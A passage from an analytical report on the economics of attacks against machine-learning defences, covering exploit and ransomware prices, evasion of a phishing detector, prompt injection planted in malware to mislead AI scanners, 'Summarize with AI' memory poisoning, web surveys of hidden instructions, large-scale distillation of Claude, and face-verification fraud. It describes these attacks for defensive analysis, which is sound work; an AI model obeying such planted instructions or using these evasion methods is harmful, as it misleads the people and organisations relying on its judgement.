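| Exploit kit, rented for three weeks | 6 | $150 | $400 | $694 | $2,000 |
| Malware with an exploit | 6 | $420 | $1,250 | $1,735 | $4,000 |
| Single exploit package | 26 | $100 | $3,000 | $2,973 | $8,000 |

An exploit kit is a ready-made system that checks a visitor's computer for known flaws, attacks one of them and installs malware. Kits were the least expensive option even though they did the most, partly because many customers shared them and their exploits were old. The median exploit appeared in a kit 294 days after the flaw became public, compared with 75 days for exploits sold separately.

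Allodi then checked which of these flaws Symantec had seen attackers exploit on a large scale. Doubling the price roughly halved the odds of exploitation at scale. For example, if an exploit had a 20% chance of widespread use, one at twice the price would have about an 11% chance. Doubling the number of replies to the advertisement doubled the odds.

This is some of the most direct evidence that higher costs reduce the use of an attack, but it consists of correlations from a small number of packages in one market. Allodi also knew only the sellers' asking prices, not what buyers paid or whether a sale took place. An exploit could also have attracted few users because it worked badly rather than because of its price.

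#### Access to networks and unknown flaws

An attacker can also buy access to a network that someone else has already broken into. *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (Chainalysis, 2026) quotes figures from Darkweb IQ, a company that monitors criminal markets, showing that the average price fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026. SANS, a security training organisation, gives an average asking price of $671 for 2025. Access that includes control over a company's whole network still costs much more.

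Chainalysis estimates that sellers of access received at least $14 million in 2025, while ransomware groups received about 58 times as much. This ratio doesn't measure the groups' return on investment, because many ransoms came from attacks that didn't use purchased access, and buying access is only one of the costs.

The most expensive exploits are for zero-days, flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. My TechDecisions reports that Conti bought one for Internet Explorer in 2020. It also says that many zero-days sell for several million dollars, though that isn't a figure for Conti's purchase. The same article puts deposits in Conti's main Bitcoin wallet at $2 billion over two years, which is hard to reconcile with the $180 million that Chainalysis found for 2021, so its figures may be unreliable. Still, a price in the millions is hundreds of times the price of the most expensive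 package in Allodi's market, where every flaw was already public.

### How much ransomware brings in, and for whom

Chainalysis traced $820 million in ransomware payments in 2025, 8% less than in 2024, and expects the total to approach or pass $900 million as it identifies more payments. TRM Labs estimates $850 million, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Ransomware Activity Continues to Expand But Payments to Bad Actors Stagnated* (2026). The number of victims claimed on ransomware groups' websites rose by 50%, and Chainalysis thinks the share of victims who paid may have fallen to a record low of 28%. Some of the claims are false, though, because several groups reposted old names or copied them from competitors.

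Some analysts counted as many as 85 active groups. Across 85 groups, the total averages about $9.6 million each a year, but the money is divided very unevenly. Conti's estimated $180 million in 2021 was up to 30% of the ransomware payments that Chainalysis had traced for that year. Individual payments are also uneven. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) notes that a few large payments distorted the average ransom in the second quarter of 2026.

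Estimates of a typical ransom payment vary greatly with the method. Chainalysis used blockchain records and found a median of $59,556 in 2025, up from $12,738 a year earlier. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* survey gives a median of $769,000, about 13 times as much. The two companies probably observed different victims. If a small firm pays $10,000, the blockchain records the payment, but a security company may never survey the firm.

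Figures for victims' losses are an even worse guide to attackers' budgets. Krebs on Security cites an estimate that Conti's 2021 attack on Ireland's health service caused more than $600 million in damage, nearly eight times all the income that researchers could trace to Conti. Most of such a loss is the cost of disruption and repair, which no criminal receives. Companies that sell protection also have an interest in publishing high loss figures.

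### What could each attacker spend on defeating a detector?

These figures give a rough idea of how large an expense a month of a specialist's work would be for different attackers. Suppose the specialist costs $10,000, which Mango said was the most a Conti coder could earn. An ordinary Conti employee cost about $2,000, while someone who could get a well-paid legal job might want $20,000 or more to accept the risk.

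Conti, a large group, made between about $650,000 and $3 million a month. The low figure is its 20% share of $77.9 million over roughly two years, and the high figure is 20% of $180 million in a single year. LockBit's operator averaged about $110,000 a month in commissions and registration fees in 2025, or $13,000 without the largest ransom.

At Allodi's average price of $1,735, a malware seller would bring in about $8,700 a month by selling 5 copies and about $87,000 by selling 50. Both sales volumes are guesses, with no sales records to support them.

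A typical phisher's income is the least certain. MetaTrader's *Ransomware Crooks Are Busier Than Ever* cites the security company CertiK, which counted about $311 million in cryptocurrency losses to phishing in January 2026, including $284 million from a single victim. If 5,000 phishers shared the remaining $27 million, each received about $5,500, and if 50,000 did, about $550. The number of phishers is again a guess, and the figures leave out bank and card fraud. A range of $500 to $5,000 a month is at least consistent with Conti being able to hire technical staff for $1,000 to $2,000. The *Spamalytics* estimate of $7,000 a day for Storm's operators suggests that successful spammers could earn far more.

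| Attacker | Monthly income | A tenth of income | $10,000 specialist as share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical phisher | $500–$5,000 | $50–$500 | 200–2,000% |
| Malware seller | $8,700–$87,000 | $870–$8,700 | 11–115% |
| LockBit's operator, 2025 | $13,000–$110,000 | $1,300–$11,000 | 9–77% |
| Conti's core group | $650,000–$3 million | $65,000–$300,000 | 0.3–1.5% |

Attackers probably spend less than a tenth of their income on evasion. If Conti had 15 testers and crypters at $2,000 a month each and spent $5,000 a month on security products, evasion cost it $35,000 a month, or 1% to 5% of the core group's income. The figure of 15 is an assumption, but 50 would have cost only $100,000 a month.

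The result for the phisher doesn't depend much on the assumptions. Even at $2,000, a specialist would cost him 40% of his income in a good month and four times his income in a bad one. With $50 to $500 to spend, he can rent a cheap exploit kit or a tool that disguises his malware, but he can't commission research. He will use a gradient-based attack only if someone else has built it and sells it cheaply.

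The malware seller is the most likely to hire a specialist. Doing so could use up his whole income if he has 5 customers a month, but with 50 it would add only $200 to the price of each copy. Whether he can attract that many depends on how well the tool works and for how long. LockBit's operator was in a similar position, except that his ability to pay for a specialist depended on one victim.

Conti could have paid for the $20,000 gradient tool with less than a day's income. Anyone who predicts that a group like that won't use costly attacks has to argue that it has better uses for the money, not that it can't afford them. At the early 2026 average price, $10,000 would buy access to 22 networks. The group would still have to avoid detection inside those networks, so access doesn't fully replace evasion. But to be worth buying, the specialist's tool would have to bring in at least as much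 as the extra victims.

### How the figures are moving

Several prices in these budgets have since fallen. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given score on an AI benchmark falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that cost $1,000 in model fees would cost about $77 a year later. Since computing was already a small part of the cost of most attacks, the fall matters mainly where a model replaces paid labour, such as writing and testing code. Conti's wages date from 2021, so they may overstate what some of that work costs now.

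Darkweb IQ attributes the lower price of network access partly to AI-assisted tools and partly to a large supply of stolen passwords. Lower prices don't necessarily raise an attacker's profits, because competitors pay less too. Total ransom payments fell in 2025 despite many more claimed attacks, which suggests that attackers were doing more work for each dollar.

In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people who combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The agency found these attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them (CyberScoop, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). So far, attackers have applied the savings it observed to familiar attacks,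 which were already cheap.

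## What attackers have been seen doing to machine-learning systems

Premise 2 is that an attacker can usually reach a goal by several routes, and premise 4 is that the cheap routes still work. Testing them requires records of what attackers did to real systems, and few are public. The most detailed one covers a commercial phishing detector in July 2022. Since 2025, security companies have also reported attackers writing text for AI systems to read.

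### A month of pages that confused a phishing detector

To find out whether criminals use gradient-based attacks, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database in August 2022, when this public collection held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The keyword "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They found no incident in which anyone had computed gradients.

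They then asked a security company for the logs of its phishing detector. The detector combines several image classifiers for tasks such as identifying logos, comparing a page's appearance with that of known sites and looking for login forms. It allows or blocks most pages automatically and sends uncertain cases to human analysts.

The researchers restricted their search to imitations of the 40 domains that phishers targeted most that month. The detector processed hundreds of thousands of inputs in July and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers went through the screenshots and judged whether someone might have altered each one to fool the model. They stopped at 100 candidates, after about 4,600 pages. The other pages had confused the detector because they looked unlike anything in its training data, for instance when a company had a new logo.

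Many of the 100 pages used more than one tactic, so the counts add up to 147.

| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Altered company name in the logo | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several overlapping or repeated forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised login words, such as "Passwrd" | 6 |
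| Masking | 3 |

The researchers found no clear evidence that attackers used gradients to make any of these pages. A phisher needs only an image editor and a guess about what the detector looks for. Phishers have used such tricks against text-recognition software for decades. The detector then can't classify the page without a human. An analyst may still block it, but phishing pages are so short-lived that the delay could be enough for the phisher.

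The study is good evidence that simple tricks sometimes work, but it can't show how often, because nobody counted the pages with blurred logos that the detector blocked immediately. Some of the tactics may also have been accidents. A careless phisher can end up with a blurred logo just by copying a small image, though a misspelled "password" is harder to explain as an accident.

Deliberate tricks also caused the detector far less difficulty than pages that were new to it. About 2% of the reviewed pages were candidates for such tricks, which would imply roughly 200 among all 9,174.

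### Hiding malware inside another program

The 2020 malware contest tested a cheap attack against defenders who expected to be attacked. In the first phase, contestants submitted detectors that had to catch at least 90% of malware, wrongly flag no more than 1% of harmless files and answer within five seconds. In the second phase, attackers received 50 malicious Windows programs and could change them in any way that kept them working. They could also submit files to the detectors and see the estimated probability that each was malicious.

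Quiring and colleagues won the defence phase with a detector that, according to Apruzzese and colleagues, combined known malware signatures with machine learning and had an extra layer against attackers who query repeatedly. It stopped 77% of the malware that contestants submitted. But Ceschin and colleagues won the attack phase by embedding the malware in another program, and all 50 of their programs got past this detector too. They wrote that they deliberately used known, simple techniques instead of the complex ones in the research literature.

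The 77% figure is therefore weak evidence of how the detector would do against an attacker who knows the right trick. The winners of the following year's phishing contest also succeeded through knowledge of their field, without computing gradients. Both contests show that low-effort attacks existed, but not whether criminals choose them. The winning malware detector also examined files without running them, whereas a commercial product that monitors a program after it starts has another chance to catch the hidden malware.

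### Malware with messages for AI analysts

Many companies now use a language model to judge whether a suspicious file is dangerous. The model receives the company's instructions and the file's contents as one continuous text, so it can treat a sentence in the file as an instruction. Attackers exploit this by planting commands in text the model will read, a technique called prompt injection. When the model serves as a malware detector, prompt injection is a form of evasion. The attacker only has to write a few sentences of ordinary language and doesn't need to query the model or know its internals.

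An early case appeared in June 2025, when someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded a malware sample to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many security products. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) reports that the sample contained text asking an AI model to ignore its earlier instructions and declare that there was no malware. The trick failed on the two models the company tried, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1. The program also looked unfinished, since it printed the data it had collected on the screen instead of sending it to anyone. Its author may have been experimenting.

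In another case, the attempt may have backfired. The security company Koi examined a malicious package on npm, a public library of reusable code, and found a line assuring the reader that the code was legitimate. Koi's scanner flagged the package because of this line, which no other part of the program used. The package had about 17,000 downloads over two years, but there is no evidence that the line contributed to them.

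A more effective version appeared in June 2026 in a new wave of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through npm packages. The attacker put text that looked like forbidden material about weapons at the top of the file, to make the model refuse to read on rather than to ask it for a favourable verdict. Cohen (2026) tested the file on several models in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*. Claude refused in every setup. Gemini found the malware in its chatbot, but a safety filter blocked its answer when Cohen used the programming interface. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and identified both the malware and the trick.

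A refusal helps the attacker only if the company's system treats "no answer" as "nothing found", and even then other checks can catch the file. Cohen lists several warning signs that needed no language model, such as code that ran during installation in a package that should have contained only type definitions. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) similarly says that the trick works against systems that rely naively on a language model but not against conventional detection. The attacker therefore gained a chance against some companies by writing only a paragraph.

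Well-funded attackers also use prompt injection, as a cheap addition to more expensive methods. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* describes Mac malware containing 38 fake system messages intended to make an AI analyst abandon its work. SentinelLABS is highly confident that the malware belongs to a group of operations aligned with North Korea. Paganini (2026) reports that conventional scanners that inspect files without running them did not detect it at the time. The fake messages are unlikely to be the reason, because such scanners don't follow instructions written in English. The attackers had evidently put work into the rest of the program, which encrypted its communications and hid its access credentials from logs.

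In these cases, adding the text cost almost nothing, so the attacker didn't need a high success rate to benefit. The main drawback is that a scanner may recognise the text as a sign of malware, as Koi's did.

### Companies that want AI assistants to recommend them

Businesses as well as criminals manipulate AI systems cheaply. In February, Microsoft (2026) described companies that add "Summarize with AI" buttons to their websites. Clicking the button opens an AI assistant with a pre-filled request to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source in future conversations. Some assistants permanently store what they are asked to remember, so one click could influence their recommendations for months.

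Microsoft found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies during 60 days of reviewing links in email traffic. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. A company needed only to install a free plugin or copy ready-made code, which their makers advertised as a way to appear more often in AI answers. Microsoft attributes the technique's rapid spread to these tools. It calls the technique "recommendation poisoning", although poisoning usually means tampering with training data, and these companies changed an assistant's stored memories instead.

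The companies' gains are uncertain. Microsoft reports that results differed between assistants and changed over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some earlier cases on its own assistant. It gives no figures for extra recommendations or sales, but a company that spends ten minutes on a plugin can accept that uncertainty.

#### How common are hidden instructions?

Two groups have searched much of the public web for instructions aimed at AI systems. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) checked 1.2 billion addresses from an October 2025 archive and found 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. They also used specialised search engines for internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387. Most were copies, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of the total.

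About 8,900 of the instructions were meant to disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense. Roughly 4,100 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted text, 1,500 to promote a product, website or person, and only 13 to extract secrets. Site owners had written most of the instructions, often to annoy or identify the programs that collect their content, so much of this activity is closer to deterrence than to crime.

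Models rarely followed the instructions. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, the highest rate was 8%, reached only when a smaller model received the page as plain text. When the researchers preserved more of the page's structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. But even a 1% rate can be worthwhile if each attempt is free. If AI systems visit a page 10,000 times and follow the instructions 1% of the time, a line the owner wrote once influences 100 answers.

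In April 2026, Google reported a similar search for instructions to AI systems on web pages. It looked for known phrases in a web archive, had its Gemini model classify the matches and then had people check the results. Most of the instructions were pranks, promotions, guidance for AI summaries or attempts to keep AI systems away. A few tried to steal data or delete files, but these were crude. Security researchers had published more advanced methods of stealing data in 2025, and Google saw no sign of attackers using them on a large scale. It found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025, although it gave no totals.

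Google suggests an economic explanation. Prompt injection used to be difficult, and even when it worked, the AI system often couldn't carry out the attacker's instructions reliably. Google expects more attacks, and more sophisticated ones, because AI agents can now do more and attackers can automate their own work. This is reasonable, but the search didn't record attackers' costs or returns, so it couldn't test the explanation.

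Both searches were also better at finding crude attacks than subtle ones. Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 phrases, many of them variations on "ignore previous instructions", and reported that 99% of the instructions they found were direct attempts to replace the model's task. That result partly reflects the search terms, which could easily have missed a polite request to remember a company as a trusted source, like those Microsoft found. Google's archive also left out most social media and any page behind a login.

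### Not observed, not used, not worth using

These cases support premises 2 and 4 fairly well. Attackers have cheap methods, and some still work against some systems. Drawing conclusions about the expensive attacks missing from the record is much harder, because three different claims are easily confused.

- *Not observed* means that no public record shows a criminal using a gradient-based attack.
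- *Not used* means that criminals don't use such attacks, or do so too rarely to matter.
- *Not worth using* means that a criminal who tried one would do worse than with a cheaper method.

The evidence directly supports the claim that certain attacks have not been observed, but the case for using attacker cost as a guide requires that they are not worth using. Apruzzese and colleagues think it sensible to conclude that phishers would choose simple methods over ones that need more computation, but acknowledge that only the attacker could say for certain how he made a page. In a 2023 talk, they asked whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

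#### Why an attack might leave no record

An attack enters the public record only if a defender notices it, works out how the attacker did it and tells others. The phishing study could have missed a gradient-based attack at any of these steps.

The researchers reviewed only uncertain pages, so they would have missed any page the detector confidently accepted. Reviewing uncertain pages makes sense for attacks that stop as soon as they cross the detector's threshold, because those pages stay close to it. But a phisher who prepares a page on a surrogate model can't see the real detector's score, so he has good reason to keep altering the page until it is well past the surrogate's threshold. The best of these pages might never look uncertain to the real detector. The study also covered only the 40 most imitated domains, so it would have missed a targeted attacker who copied a small company's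 login page.

Even when defenders find an altered page, they may not be able to tell how the attacker chose the alterations. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who uses the same search as a gradient-based method but tries random changes instead of computing which ones to try. Both searches could produce similar files, so a defender could mistake the random search for a gradient-based attack. A defender could also mistake a gradient-based attack for guesswork if a phisher computed gradients on a surrogate model, learned that the logo matters most and then blurred it by hand.

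An invented example shows how many such pages the researchers could have missed. Suppose phishers used gradients to make 1,000 pages that month, and 5% of those pages received an uncertain score. If the researchers reviewed half of the uncertain pages and could recognise the method on one in ten, they would expect to identify 2.5 pages. The chance of identifying none would be about 8%, or about 78% if phishers had made only 100 pages this way. On these assumptions, finding none is fairly strong evidence against 1,000 such pages but very weak evidence against 100. If the method leaves no recognisable trace, finding none isn't evidence against either number.

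Defenders also have little reason to look for attacks they consider unlikely. In a discussion with the reviewers of their paper, Apruzzese and colleagues explain that Facebook has more trouble detecting spammers who imitate ordinary users carefully and post rarely. They consider it acceptable for one layer of the system to miss these spammers, because such attacks cost a lot, bring in little per post and should therefore be rare. This may well be the right way to spend a defence budget, but the low number of such attacks recorded can't then serve as independent proof that they are rare.

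#### Incident databases

Companies seldom publish the attacks they do notice, partly to protect their customers' privacy and partly to avoid revealing how their systems work. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) found that few incident databases cover AI security, and predicts that this will change once laws such as the EU AI Act make reporting mandatory. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) notes that AI lacks a widely shared, successful reporting practice like the one for software vulnerabilities. The two and six results from 2022 therefore partly reflect a lack of reporting.

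Coverage has improved since then. The AI Incident Database now includes a report on the malware prototype from June 2025, and the OECD's monitor covers several recent cases. The OECD entries need checking, however, because two of their AI-written summaries differ from the original reports. *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) reports more than 50 companies, whereas Microsoft counted 50 requests from 31 companies. *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis* (2026) presents the fake messages as having misled AI tools, whereas SentinelLABS describes only what the attackers designed them to do.

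Repetition can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) write that no concrete evidence shows a real attacker using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector. They cite the 2022 paper by Apruzzese and colleagues, whose fieldwork concerned phishing pages, so their statement adds no new observation. More usefully, they argue that outsiders can't send test inputs to a detector inside a company's network and read its outputs, and that network traffic has to follow strict rules, which limits what an attacker can change.

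The lack of reports does suggest that costly attacks are uncommon. Gartner, a consultancy, predicted in 2020 that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would use poisoned training data, stolen models or altered inputs like those in the research literature (quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues). If anything close to that had happened, even poor reporting should have turned up many cases. The lack of reports is much weaker evidence against attacks by a few skilled people who choose their targets carefully.

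#### What better evidence would look like

To find out whether criminals use gradients, defenders could examine a random sample of the pages their detector accepted. They would need another way to identify the phishing pages in the sample, such as later reports from banks or victims. This would find successful evasions that the 2022 study couldn't. Forensic tools that recognise how someone altered an input would also help, and Apruzzese and colleagues mention two early attempts to build them.

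Evidence from attackers may be more convincing than incident reports, because it doesn't depend on a defender noticing anything. Conti's leaked chats and the seizure of AVCheck already show attackers paying for trial and error. Investigators could also search leaked chats, seized computers and criminal markets for surrogate models. If they found none, groups that nobody has exposed might still use them, but the result would be better evidence of what criminals use than another search of incident reports.

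Even if criminals were proven not to use gradient-based attacks, those attacks could still be profitable. Criminals may not know how to carry them out, lack a convenient tool, or keep doing what has worked before. General unfamiliarity with AI is an unlikely reason, since Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers now use generative models in their own operations on an industrial scale. But asking a model to write code takes much less expertise than training a surrogate model and computing gradients on it.

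The most informative evidence would come from how attackers respond when an attack becomes cheaper or easier. If someone released an easy tool for gradient-based evasion and criminals still ignored it after a year or two, the attack would probably not be worth using even when it took little money or effort. If they adopted it within weeks, the cost or difficulty of building the tool must have been the main reason they had not used the attack before. The spread of the "Summarize with AI" buttons looks like this kind of rapid adoption, but Microsoft has no count from before the free tools appeared. Attackers had not widely adopted the published methods for stealing data through prompt injection by early 2026, either because the returns were too low or because not enough time had passed.

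Defenders could also learn from blocking a cheap attack. If a phishing detector learned to read blurred and cropped logos reliably, phishers might switch to another simple trick, target companies with weaker detectors, or start investing in surrogate models. Only the move to surrogate models would show that criminals had been passing up an attack worth its cost because cheaper tricks worked.

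## When costly attacks pay and cheap ones do not

The case for using attacker cost as a guide leaves room for expensive attacks. An attacker should pay for one when its extra chance of success is worth more than its extra cost. Suppose a cheap route works with probability s_C and a costly one with probability s_E. Let V be what a success is worth to the attacker, Δc the extra cost per attempt, ΔF the extra fixed cost, and n the number of attempts that share it. The costly route beats the cheap one when

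$$V\,(s_E - s_C) \;>\; \Delta c + \frac{\Delta F}{n}$$

Four conditions make this more likely.

1. A success is worth a great deal, so V is large.
2. Many uses or many buyers share the fixed cost, so n is large.
3. The defender has closed the cheap routes, so s_C is low.
4. The attacker wants something other than money, so V has no price.

Even a valuable target gives attackers no reason to use a sophisticated attack unless simpler ones work less well. In an invented example, a tool adds $20,000 in fixed cost and nothing per attempt, and raises the success rate from the 30% of a cheap attack to 80%. For a single attempt, the tool is worth buying if a success brings in more than $40,000. Over 1,000 attempts, each success needs to bring in only more than $40. If the defender cuts the cheap attack's success rate to 5%, those thresholds fall to about $26,700 and $27. If the cheap attack also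 worked 80% of the time, the tool would not be worth buying however much a success brought in.

### A very large return: copying language models

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distill their own models. Distilling a competitor's model without permission is a form of model extraction and takes a huge number of queries.

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had more than 16 million exchanges (a request and its reply) with the company's model, Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a June letter covered in Ofonagoro's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026), Anthropic attributed another 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators linked to Alibaba. The numbers were much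 higher by September. The table shows the campaigns for which Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) gives a count, with daily averages calculated from its totals.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
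| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The June and September figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so they shouldn't be added together.

Other developers report the same kind of activity. Taipei Times (2026) describes a memo in which OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek was using disguised methods to collect outputs from OpenAI's models. Just Security adds that, according to OpenAI, DeepSeek employees wrote code to automate this and sent their requests through third-party services to hide the source. Google Threat Intelligence Group found a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts intended to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, which Google normally summarises before showing it to users.

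#### What the copying might cost

None of the three companies has published what the copiers spent, but the cost can be roughly estimated. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* On that basis, the Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns reported in February produced 150 to 400 billion tokens, which would have cost $1.5 million to $4 million at an assumed average price of $10 per million tokens. The same assumptions give $15 million to $38 million for Alibaba's 151 million exchanges. The companies may have paid much less, since Anthropic says the networks that supplied the accounts used stolen credit cards and access credentials.

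OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. A company facing a bill that size would recover $4 million spent on copying a model if the copying saved it more than 4% of the total, so it wouldn't need to reproduce the whole model.

Fake accounts probably add little to the copiers' costs. The February figures work out at about 670 exchanges per account. If replacing an account cost $10, that would add 1.5 cents to each exchange, compared with 10 to 25 cents for the tokens at the price assumed above. Anthropic would have to close each account after 40 to 100 exchanges for the accounts to cost the copiers as much as the tokens.

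#### What the copying is worth

The return is harder to estimate than the cost, and laboratory results may overstate it. *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025) tested attacks on a model that analyses networks of connected items. The original took 56 hours of processor time to train, and a copy took about five minutes, or 0.15% as long. This comparison leaves out the cost of the queries, and the copy only had to reproduce the original's numerical outputs, which is much less than building a competitive language model requires.

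In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert argues that copied answers are mainly useful early, when a developer trains a model on about a million worked examples. Most of the later improvement comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts at a task and learns from the results. Another model's answers can't replace those attempts. The strongest model also isn't always the best one to copy. Lambert expects copying to matter less as developers spend more on reinforcement learning, although it can still help a company enter a field where it is far behind.

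A million examples may be enough, but Alibaba collected 151 million exchanges, perhaps partly because an AI agent can use dozens of exchanges on one programming task. Anthropic also reports that the companies used Claude for other work, such as grading answers and cleaning data. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, and Moonshot showed those customers Claude's replies as if they came from its own model. This gave both companies realistic prompts at no extra cost, and Lambert notes that good prompts are often the hardest part of the data to get.

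In its own experiments, Anthropic found substantial gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Both sides have a stake in the question. Anthropic competes with the accused companies and supports restrictions on chip exports to China, while Lambert has helped build open models that use other models' outputs. The copiers' behaviour is more informative than either side's opinion. They kept returning after Anthropic closed their accounts, so they presumably thought the data was worth more than it cost, though they could have been wrong.

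Copying a model is expensive, but it may still be the cheapest way for these companies to get what they want. Google Threat Intelligence Group points out that anyone who wanted a company's technical secrets used to have to break into its network, whereas ordinary access is enough when the company sells a language model as a service. Lambert makes a similar point about computing power, that getting into a forbidden service is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. These campaigns therefore fit the cheapest-path argument, even though a ranking of attacks by number of queries would have put them near the bottom.

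#### How good is the evidence?

Most of the numbers come from companies that say they are victims, and Chinese commentators dispute the accusations. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who calls distillation a common industry technique and the accusations an attempt to hold back China. Distillation is common, but that doesn't address the fake accounts.

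US government agencies support the accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and describes copying as the core of their development strategy. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the cost of copied data. Their details need some care, though, because they list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, and both came out later.

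Academic research on copying models has concentrated on other targets. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) collects 97 papers that introduce methods for copying a model's behaviour, 47 of which attack image classifiers. These papers usually measure efficiency by the number of queries, which leaves out the accounts and prompts that the campaigns against Claude needed.

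### A closed cheap route: fraud against face verification

Face verification is meant to stop criminals from using someone else's name and identity number. If it works, they have to find another method or give up.

In 2021, the South China Morning Post reported on two people whom Shanghai prosecutors had charged with tax fraud. From 2018, the pair had bought personal data and high-resolution photographs of other people's faces. The local tax system compared a live video of the user with an official photograph, so a stolen picture was not enough. The pair used an app to turn the photographs into videos of faces that nodded and blinked. A modified phone then sent these videos to the tax system instead of its camera feed. This let the pair register shell companies in other people's names and issue false tax invoices.

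MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes the phones as low-end models and puts the takings at $77 million, which is almost certainly too high. That figure matches the face value of the invoices, about 500 million yuan, and someone who sells a false invoice normally gets a small percentage of its face value. With a fee of 1%, the pair would have made about $770,000. If the phones, data and software cost them $10,000, their profit was about 76 times what they spent, not counting the risk of prison. The fee and the outlay are assumptions, but the fraud would have been very profitable even if the outlay had been ten times as high.

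Closing the simplest route pushed these attackers towards a more elaborate one, as the third condition predicts, but they made their method only as elaborate as it had to be. They assembled it from parts they bought, and they needed no gradients, surrogate model or knowledge of how the face-recognition model worked.

Another fraudster got past a face check with a wig. According to MITRE, he filed at least 180 false claims for unemployment benefits in California in 2020 and 2021 and received at least $3.4 million. The verification company ID.me compared each applicant's selfie with the photograph on a driving licence. He forged licences that combined victims' details with pictures of himself in different wigs, then took matching selfies. The face-recognition model may well have worked correctly, since the two pictures did show the same person. A better model would not have helped, because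 the licences were forged.

### A shared fixed cost: the Cylance bypass

Some attacks take an expert to discover but almost no effort to repeat. In 2019, the Australian security company Skylight Cyber published *Cylance, I Kill You!*, an analysis of an antivirus product that relied heavily on machine learning. Its researchers reverse-engineered the product to learn how it scored files and found that it gave unusually favourable scores to those resembling a particular video game. When they appended text strings from the game's program file to 384 malicious files, the product accepted nearly 90% of them.

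Discovering the trick required skilled reverse engineering, but anyone who had the strings could then attach them to a piece of malware without changing how the malware behaved. In the formula, ΔF is large for the first attacker and close to zero for everyone who copies the attack.

It also helped that Cylance's product ran on customers' computers, so the researchers could study their own copy for as long as they liked. Someone attacking a detector on a company's servers has to send queries that the company can see.

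Cylance disputed that the bypass was universal and changed the model within days. Skylight had shown that the bypass worked in tests, but not that criminals used it, and the quick fix left criminals little time to start. A shared attack can spread quickly, but the defender then has only one pattern to remove.

The companies copying Claude also shared and amortized costs. Anthropic found one that tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which suggests that the same suppliers served several customers. SenseTime avoided much of the work by buying transcripts that other services had recorded.

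### Goals without a price

An attacker who doesn't want money has no obvious point at which an attack becomes too expensive, but he still has a reason to compare methods. If two methods would give a spy the same documents, the one that uses less staff and money leaves more of both for the next target.

Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that during 2025 it saw no direct attacks on advanced AI models from the state-backed and propaganda groups it tracks, but many of them used Gemini to make familiar attacks cheaper. The Iranian group APT42 gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona likely to get a response. A North Korean group that poses as recruiters used it to look up job roles and salaries at defence companies. A Chinese group used it several days a week to fix its code and do research.

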